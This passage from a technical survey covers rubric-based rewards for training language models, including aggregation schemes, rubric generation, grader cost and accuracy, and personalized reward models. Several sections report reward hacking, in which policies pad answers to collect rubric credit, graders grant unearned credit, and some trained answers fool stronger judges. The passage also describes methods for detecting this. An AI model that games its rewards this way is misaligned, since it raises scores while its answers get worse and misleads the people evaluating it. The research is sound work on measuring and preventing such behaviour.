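- a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as conciseness, for every prompt
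- a rubric for each prompt with explicit aggregation, in which essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9
- a rubric for each prompt with implicit aggregation

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. It beat Direct-Likert by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its lead over Reference-Likert was small but consistent. The generic list did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because it left out the requirements particular to each prompt.

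The HealthBench evaluation partly resembles the training, because the benchmark also scores answers against rubrics and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the final answers. GPQA-Diamond is more independent of the training setup, and the gain there was smaller.

In a second experiment, the researchers held out 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 others. All the rubric rewards in this comparison used implicit aggregation.

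| Training method | Score on the held-out conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating alone | 23.9 |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics clearly beat an unguided rating. But rubrics written without a reference answer only match a grader that is given one, since their lead of 0.3 points is negligible. Model-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by physicians. Small gaps are weak evidence here, because o3-mini's rubrics with reference answers led to a score of 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another.

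The other comparison varied the rubric's design. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so a broader list helped. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at writing pitfalls because this requires anticipating the policy's most likely mistakes.

### What a weighted sum encourages

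With a weighted sum, minor successes can offset a serious failure. In the syrup example, the answer that recommends a double dose scores 0.3. An answer that only warns against doubling also scores 3/10 = 0.3, so a dangerous answer and a safe but incomplete one get the same reward.

Training on rubrics can raise a model's rubric score while making its answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with explicit aggregation and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote about whether the answer gets the main decision right. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and answers became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained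 model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. A language model scored both measures, but two graders that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

The proposed explanation is that each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water may increase the reward equally, but the policy can include the reminder in almost every answer. The incentive was present before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about 1 point, so the penalty for deleting the key recommendation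 was no larger than the noise.

Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore appropriateness, but changing how the criteria were aggregated, without rewording them, restored some of it. Grading the list of criteria as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the loss, which supports the earlier finding in favour of implicit aggregation. Grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it recovered a third of the loss.

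The paper's method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The harm also depended on the domain, since in creative writing the same two graders almost always preferred the policy trained with the ordinary sum. This may be because no single decision in a piece of writing matters as much as the decision to send a patient to hospital.

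A criterion's influence on the reward can also differ from its weight in the rubric. Some systems replace the yes-or-no mark with a continuous score, the log-probability that the grader answers "yes" minus the log-probability that it answers "no". If meeting one criterion raises this score by 30 on average and meeting another raises it by 10, the first has three times as much influence when their weights are equal.

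Correcting the imbalance by rescaling the scores, so that every criterion has the same average gap, can make the rankings less accurate. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Mistral-7B as the grader, using the correct labels to calculate the gaps. The share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's score. Converting the scores to yes or no reduced the share to 31.41%, since it creates many ties. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better. This keeps the information in the grader's confidence but reduces the effect of extreme scores.

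*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of rubric marks with a model from educational testing. The model treats the pattern of marks as evidence about one underlying quality, as an exam board might estimate ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than GRPO with the usual reward across four test sets, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard criteria. It can also select which criteria to grade, which reduces calls to the grader.

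### Rubrics from experts

Rubrics written by experts take a lot of labour. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. At the same rate, a training set of 20,000 prompts would need about 190,000 criteria.

One way to use less expert time is to write a single rubric for a narrow task and apply it to every prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard for an agent that rewrites a user's question before searching a document collection. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).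 A grader scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is the weighted sum of half of each score. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 therefore give 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. Before training, the team compared the grader's scores with expert labels it had set aside.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, learned from a blend of this score and an automatic score for the passages its rewrites retrieved. The table below gives the share of questions whose top three results included the answer, and the share of GRPO groups in which the rewards varied enough to produce an update.

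| Reward | Answer in top three (%) | Groups with an update (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.91 | – |
| Right or wrong | 67.96 | 6.5 |
| Graded retrieval score | 71.94 | 41.4 |
| Graded retrieval score and rubric | 73.62 to 74.00 | 43.9 to 44.6 |

The graded retrieval score raised the share of groups that produced an update more than sixfold, but more than half of the groups still produced none. The resulting policy did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric barely changed the number of groups that produced an update, so its benefit came mainly from better updates. Two graders that were not used in training and were not given a rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher.

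The six-point gain over the right-or-wrong reward overstates the method's benefit, because that reward made the search worse than it was without rewriting. The gain over no rewriting was about two points. Although the researchers work in finance, they tested the method on Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset, and scored retrieval by whether the passages contained known answers. The experiment therefore supports using a small, shared expert rubric for a narrow task, but it doesn't show that such a rubric can capture financial expertise.

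### Rubrics from models and preference pairs

A frontier model can write a prompt's rubric in one call, and that rubric is reused for every rollout. Reference answers may cost more. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, and the policies trained on those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on the held-out HealthBench conversations. When o3-mini was given the reference answers, the score of the policy trained on its rubrics rose from 32.4% to 35.9%, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the six writers.

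A model can write rubrics from preference pairs instead of reference answers. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and ask for criteria that explain the choice. Some criteria are hard rules stated in the prompt, such as a length limit, and others are principles, such as sound reasoning or original language. The model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict doesn't match the original preference.

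Rubric-RM is a pair of Qwen3-8B models fine-tuned on the remaining examples. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses that rubric to compare two answers. The pair averaged 70.1% on ten tests of choosing the better answer, compared with 61.7% for the best existing grader of similar size and 57.7% for a Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics without fine-tuning.

In one test, the task was to describe a character vividly in fewer than two paragraphs. Rubric-RM listed the length limit as a hard rule and chose the shorter answer. Two other graders chose the longer, more colourful answer, although it broke the limit.

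The gains in policy training were smaller. Liu and colleagues used Rubric-RM to label preference pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy's average on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 77.3% to 79.5%, while labels from a conventional reward model, Skywork, lowered it to 76.0%. A version of Rubric-RM for science and medicine raised the score on HealthBench from 21.6% to 23.8%.

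Contrastive generation does not need experts to write rubrics, but it does need preference pairs, which are not always labelled by people. For the medical and science data, an ensemble of reward models chose the best and worst answers, so the rubrics may partly describe what those models score highly.

### When a rubric misleads the grader

A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained graders without rubrics, then had the original models write rubrics for them. On a hard set of answer pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, an average rubric made little difference. They then had GPT-5 rate the rubrics and selected 300 pairs that each had at least one good rubric and one bad one.

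| Rubric | Accuracy with Tulu3-8B (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Bad | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The measurement of the effect's size is partly circular, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on whether they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. Still, the results show that graders follow a rubric even when it leads them to the wrong answer.

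C2 trains the rubric writer and the grader using only preference pairs. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics. The system then calculates a margin, the log-probability the model assigns to the correct choice minus that of the wrong one, without a rubric and with each rubric. A rubric is helpful if it makes the margin positive and higher than it was without a rubric, and misleading if it makes the margin negative and lower than before. If the margin is −0.4 without a rubric, a rubric that raises it to 0.3 is helpful and one that lowers it to −1.2 is misleading. One that raises it to −0.1 is neither, because the model still makes the wrong choice.

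DPO trains the writer on these examples, with the most helpful rubric as the preferred output and the most misleading as the rejected one. GRPO trains the grader to classify each rubric as helpful or misleading before comparing the answers. At inference, if the grader classifies a rubric as misleading, it judges the answers again without a rubric.

Compared with graders that used no rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara's C2 raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.0% to 58.3% with Tulu3-8B and from 74.7% to 78.5% with Qwen3-8B. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 6.5 points, on RM-Bench. With Qwen3-8B, C2 matched a grader that received rubrics from a model four times as large. But with Tulu3-8B, it fell far short of the 70.4% reached with such rubrics, so a weak model still benefits greatly from rubrics written by a better one.

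DPO on C2's labels also produced a better policy, raising Tulu3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat, to 25.0%, compared with 19.0% using labels from the grader without rubrics. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgement, but it still led by roughly two points when the grader without rubrics used the same amount of compute to take a majority vote.

The ability to reject rubrics matters most when many of them are bad. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of the ordinary Qwen3-8B grader fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%.

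### Learning rubrics by trial and error

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, a system that trains both the rubric writer and the grader with reinforcement learning. It treats the rubric as a latent action, an intermediate step for which the data contain no correct answer. The writer produces a rubric, the grader uses it to compare two answers, and the writer receives a reward of 1 if the grader picks the preferred answer and 0 otherwise. The grader receives the same reward, plus another for addressing every criterion in the required format.

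Training alternates between the rubric writer and the grader, because training both at once would make each learn from a model that was still changing. The grader goes first because a grader that makes many mistakes gives the rubric writer a noisy signal. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy across ten tests from 74.8% to 72.4%. Rubric-RM scored 70.1% on the same tests.

Rubric-ARM compares answers in pairs, but GRPO needs a score for each rollout. Xu and colleagues therefore compare each rollout with an answer the policy generates without random sampling, and they run the comparison in both orders. A rollout scores 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it wins neither. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over several instruction-following and chat scores rose from 46.8 to 55.4. The average was 52.3 when RM-R1, another reasoning grader, supplied the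 reward.

C2 and Rubric-ARM both judge a rubric by whether it leads to the recorded choice, so a rubric can do well even if its criteria are unsound. For example, if people in the training data tended to prefer longer answers, a rubric that rewards detail could do well just because it favours length. But people can at least read a rubric, unlike the parameters of a conventional reward model.

### Recovering a rubric from a reward model

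Because rubrics are readable, they can also help researchers study what existing reward models learn. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes ARGO, which searches for a rubric that makes a grader reproduce a reward model's choices. A language model proposes rubrics, and a fixed grader uses each one to compare pairs of answers. A rubric earns a higher reward the closer the grader's preference probabilities are to the reward model's. The prompt for each new round includes the results of earlier attempts.

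The team applied ARGO to reward models trained on the choices of two groups, one similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. For the first group, the rubrics reached about 76% agreement on new pairs. Rubrics that ARGO fitted directly to the users' choices reached about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out some of the noise in individual judgements.

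A short list of criteria can therefore account for much of a reward model's behaviour, though guessing would give 50% agreement and a grader would get many easy pairs right without the criteria. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from using one rubric for every kind of chat. Sodhi and colleagues note that a single rubric can be too coarse for tasks as different as sales reports and legal documents, and suggest adding criteria for each prompt.

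The rubrics revealed preferences that developers might not want to reinforce. The rubric for ordinary users favoured concrete output such as code and lists, even if it had "minor inaccuracies", and a confident tone that accepted the user's premise. The expert group's rubric put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons didn't work.

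Early rubrics for the expert group contained many caps and overrides, such as a maximum score for any answer with an invented citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these and left the grader to weigh the criteria, which improved agreement. Strict groups of criteria did protect medical answers in the other experiment, but that experiment tests what happens after a policy has trained against the rubric, while ARGO tests how well a rubric predicts choices between existing answers. Rules that add little to prediction may still be useful in training, where a policy's score can rise without its answers improving.

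Sodhi and colleagues do not settle whether developers can remove an unwanted preference by editing the rubric. Testing this would require training policies on the edited rubric and checking whether their behaviour changes without new problems appearing.

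## How accurate and how costly a rubric grader needs to be

The choice of grader determines much of the cost of training on rubrics and how often the policy gets credit it hasn't earned. Two studies seem to reach different conclusions about how good the grader has to be. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that some very cheap graders trained policies almost as well as the best grader they tried. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a policy trained with a weak grader increasingly earned credit for criteria it had not met. Even when the policy was trained with a strong grader, judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

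Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, and Plesner and colleagues work at Handshake AI (Plesner is also at ETH Zurich). Both companies have a commercial interest in training data. According to Josh Bersin's *Handshake Acquires Uplimit*, Handshake pays students and experts to label data and train models for AI vendors, a business similar to Scale AI's. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, says the team at Handshake focuses on producing data to train frontier models. Both findings could suit a seller of data. If cheap graders are good enough, developers have more money for prompts and rubrics, and if a strong grader can't make up for a poor rubric, better rubrics are worth paying for. But this shared interest doesn't explain why the teams' findings differ.

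### Prices and training results

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench conversations. They also trained the largest on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics. To find graders, they compared the verdicts of 52 language models with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement ranged from 50.9% to 95.5% among the models that gave usable verdicts, and they chose 12 of the 52 to supply rewards.

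Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the trained policies on held-out tasks. These three reference graders were too expensive to use in training. All three agreed on 81.5% of a sample of 454 criteria.

The table gives the resources needed to grade answers to HealthBench prompts, which had 11.6 criteria on average.

| Grader | Price per 1,000 answers | Tokens per answer (rounded) | Calls per answer |
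|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | $0.08 | 6,200 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | 5,500 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | 5,500 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | 17,100 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | 21,300 | 11.6 |

The reference graders judged one criterion per call, while the training graders judged up to three. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that grading several criteria together takes fewer calls but loses some accuracy. Most of the price difference, however, comes from the price per token. Claude Opus 4.6 used 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much.

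A 100-step training run in this study scores about 96,000 rollouts. At the listed prices, grading them would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6, $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $8 with GPT-OSS 20B. The actual cost would depend on how much longer the answers became during training. Developers can also run Gemma 4 26B themselves. On one H100 graphics card, it took about 0.51 seconds per rollout, or roughly 14 hours for the whole run. That is much slower than scoring with programs, but most projects that can train an 8-billion-parameter model can afford it.

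To measure how much quality the cheaper graders give up, Plesner and colleagues compared each choice with whichever grader produced the best policy in a given test. The score gap is the difference between the two policies' scores. They also calculated the share of the possible improvement that the choice keeps:

share kept = (score with the chosen grader − untrained score) / (best score − untrained score).

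If the untrained model scores 0.30, the best policy 0.40 and the chosen grader's policy 0.38, the gap to the best policy is 0.02 and the chosen grader keeps 80% of the improvement. Always using Gemma 4 26B gave an average gap of 0.010 and kept 95% of the improvement. Using the cheapest grader that agreed with the reference on at least 80% of criteria, usually GPT-OSS 20B, gave a gap of 0.027 and kept 82%.

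These averages probably make the cheap graders look somewhat better than they are. The researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing that it had the best average results, so its 95% includes some luck. They also ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so gaps of a point or two are hard to interpret.

The averages also cover only the 8-billion-parameter policy and hide a large loss in medicine. On a mix of hard and ordinary HealthBench tasks, the rule that chose the cheapest acceptable grader had a gap of 0.062 and kept only 46% of the improvement. On the same mix, training smaller policies with GPT-OSS 20B as the grader lowered their scores, from 0.38 to 0.36 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.29 to 0.26 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training with Gemma 4 26B raised them to 0.39 and 0.32. Choosing GPT-OSS 20B over Gemma 4 26B would save about $35 per run, which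 is not worthwhile if the policy gets worse.

### Agreement is a weak guide to training results

The next table compares six of the 12 training graders on the hard HealthBench tasks. Agreement is the share of verdicts that matched those of the reference graders, and the other columns give the trained policies' scores by size.

| Training grader | Agreement (%) | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
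|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Very low agreement is a warning sign. LFM2 24B's agreement was barely better than chance, and the two smaller policies trained with it ended up scoring below the untrained models. The smallest policy collapsed, and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

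Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference graders on 77% of verdicts, but it still ruined policies of all three sizes. Plesner and colleagues do not know why. On financial questions, GPT-OSS 120B agreed on 90% of verdicts and produced a policy that scored 0.38, while Qwen3 Next 80B agreed on 81% and produced one that scored 0.45.

The researchers also estimated that agreement could account for about 65% of the variation in results between graders when they left out the runs with Qwen3 8B as grader. When they analysed only the largest policy and included the failed Qwen3 8B run, no single measure of agreement accounted for more than about 10%.

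One reason for the weak relationship is that GRPO uses only the differences between rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose four rollouts deserve rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and none of them meets a further criterion worth 0.4. A grader that wrongly credits all four makes four errors and gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, but the advantages are the same as with correct grading. If the grader wrongly credits only the worst rollout, the rewards are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. It agrees more often with correct grading because it makes only one error, but the update reinforces the worst rollout as strongly as the best.

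Agreement tests also use answers written before training, and a grader may be less accurate on the answers a policy produces later. Test accuracy can also fail to predict training results. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader with a checklist that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five graders. On the English part of HealthBench, the trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The highest-scoring policy was trained with GPT-4o-mini, which was the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o-mini also scored the final answers, which could have favoured that policy, although the rankings were similar when a model from another family regraded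 the answers.

The study also used disagreement between two graders to filter out doubtful rewards. If their ratings of a rollout differed by more than 30% of the scale, the system replaced the rollout's reward with the group's average, which made its advantage zero. This affected about 5% of rollouts and raised the HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347. Averaging the two ratings without the filter did worse than using the better grader alone. The 30% threshold may have involved some luck, because thresholds of 25% and 35% both did worse than no filter on the 1,000 prompts used to choose it.

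### Measuring unearned credit

Mahmoud and colleagues studied longer runs, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and another used GPT-OSS 120B as a strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92.1% in both domains.

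Because a rising reward can come from better answers, from grading errors or from both, the researchers looked only at what the policy had recently gained. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria for which the policy had earned credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by all three panel members / weight of all new credits.

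If the policy gains credit for criteria with a total weight of 20, and all three panel members reject the credit for 8 of that weight, the rate is 40%. This estimate is cautious because a credit that only two members reject does not count as rejected.

With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

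The rate can rise because the policy is finding more grading errors, or because real improvements become rarer while errors continue at the same pace. In the weak-grader runs, the panel's scores levelled off while the training reward kept rising, so both causes may have contributed.

The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 unearned credits into three types of failure:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. For the syrup question, it might credit "warns against doubling a dose and explains why" when the answer gives no explanation.
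- In 34.6%, the grader treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. It might read "be careful with medicines" as advice to ask a pharmacist.
- In 29.4%, the grader accepted something related but too imprecise, such as a general discussion of measuring syrup in place of the correct volume.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many unearned credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer of the same errors. Splitting multi-part criteria might prevent some errors in the first group, though the study did not test this.

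HealthBench provided a check with different prompts, different rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1.

| Training step | Score with the weak grader (%) | Score with the strong grader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, but still finished well above the untrained model. The other policy kept improving until step 350 and then roughly held its score.

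### Deciding when to stop

A developer who sees only the weak grader's reward has no reason to stop at step 200, because that reward is still rising. Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models would reveal the problem, but it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no grader.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to every test prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to those answers, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without:

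gap = average without the rubric − average with the rubric.

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy, without seeing the rubric, becomes more likely to write the sort of answer it writes when it sees the rubric. Those answers are a demanding target, because even before training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the rubric, but without the rubric it never scored above 0.38 during training with the weak grader.

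In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak grader, both peaked partway through training. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward gave a score 0.45% to 1.81% below it. Stopping at the right time therefore helps, but only modestly, and in the medical experiment a stronger grader improved the HealthBench score more than ideal stopping would have.

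Other researchers are trying to predict or detect exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tries to predict before training which of a grader's weaknesses a policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to look for the start of exploitation in training logs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training grader credits and a stronger grader rejects.

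With the self-internalization gap, the ideal is an answer written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric omits something that matters, the gap can close while answers get worse.

### What a better grader cannot fix

To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

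The panel also rated the answers without the rubrics, on scales from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02. The judges' instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to penalise padding may have biased the result a little. But in a separate count of factual claims, the trained policy also made more incorrect ones.

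Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and only 8.6% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

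HealthBench's own rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content. On its prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the prompts differed too and the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

A stronger grader still reduced the overall decline. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

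Answers also became longer in the other studies. On PRBench, the average answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900 with every training grader, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers reached the limit, with the highest share in a financial run graded by GPT-OSS 120B. Liu, Harrington and colleagues saw the same effect with that grader. Under a short limit, 97% of answers from the policy trained with it reached the limit, and the policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. With room for longer answers, it scored 0.322.

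This may partly explain why GPT-OSS 120B trained weaker policies than its agreement suggests. A length penalty is a simple remedy. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, it cut the average length by more than half and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

### Reconciling the two studies

Much of the apparent conflict comes from assuming that a cheap grader must be weak. Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS 120B costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which they say partly explains why weak, cheap graders remain common. But in their own comparison, GPT-OSS 20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, close to the strong grader's 92.1%. The same model graded 1,000 answers for eight cents in the other study. In Plesner and colleagues' screening, it also agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 slightly more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, at about one two-hundredth of the price. A developer can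 therefore avoid a weak grader without paying much more.

The two studies' agreement figures are not directly comparable because their prompts, rubrics and reference graders differed. The two GPT-OSS models scored about ten points lower in Plesner and colleagues' tests than in the other study. If GPT-4o-mini also lost ten points, its 83% agreement in medicine would fall to the low seventies. Ministral 14B had 72% agreement in Plesner and colleagues' tests and produced an 8-billion-parameter policy that scored 0.29 on the hard tasks, compared with 0.34 for the best. By this rough conversion, both studies suggest that a grader with agreement in the low seventies produces a real but smaller improvement. Both also found that weak graders can do harm, either by making small policies collapse or by causing a slow decline after an early peak.

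Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench, and did not test for reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues' two medical policies were only about one point apart on HealthBench after 100 steps, but 3.9 points apart by step 450. The two studies use different numbers of rollouts per step, but Plesner and colleagues' runs could easily have ended before a similar decline became visible.

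The finding about rubric-free judges is harder to reconcile with the claim that a cheap grader is good enough. Plesner and colleagues scored their trained policies with frontier models, but those models applied the same kind of rubric used in training. Such scores can show whether the training grader applied the criteria badly, but not whether the criteria left out something important, since a policy that pads its answers with relevant facts will score well with any grader that follows the rubric accurately.

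Short runs have this problem too. In the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. The drop also looked smaller when the scoring model came from the same family as the training grader.

A stronger judge model is not a complete safeguard either. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained with reasoning graders and produced answers that also fooled the stronger model used to evaluate them. Plesner and colleagues' results support using an inexpensive grader to apply a rubric if developers first check the grader in a short training run. The results do not show that the answers are better in ways the rubric leaves out. Testing that would require comparisons by people or models that have not seen the rubric.

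## Reward models with hidden preference variables

Rubrics and checkers usually apply one standard to every user, which is a problem when users want different things. Suppose half the users prefer short answers, half prefer long ones, and a reward model is trained on all their choices between the two. Users choose each kind half the time, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when both get the same score. The reward model then gives every choice a probability of 0.5, even though each user has a clear preference.

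A hidden variable can represent differences in users' taste. Let z be +1 for users who like short answers and −1 for users who like long ones, and let the short answer's score minus the long answer's score be 2z. The difference is then +2 for the first group and −2 for the second, and the reward model predicts each group's usual choice with probability 0.88. The method has to infer z from the user's earlier choices.

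More data or a larger model can't make up for a missing z. If users follow their group's taste 88% of the time, the average loss per pair is 0.69 for the single score and 0.37 for a reward model that knows z. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao et al., 2025) proves more generally that when preferences come from a mixture of groups, the loss of any single Bradley-Terry score has a floor that rises with the disagreement between the groups. If the groups are unequal, with 70% of users preferring short answers, for example, the best single score always ranks the short answer higher, which is usually wrong for the other 30%.

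### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced the method that most later work builds on or compares itself with. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) needs no demographic information, only several labelled pairs from the same person. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector.
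2. An encoder network combines the vectors and labels from one user's pairs, and outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of z. These define a Gaussian distribution, q(z | pairs), which can be wide when the choices say little about the user.
3. The system draws a z from this distribution. A second network takes z and the vector for a new answer y to a prompt x, and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).
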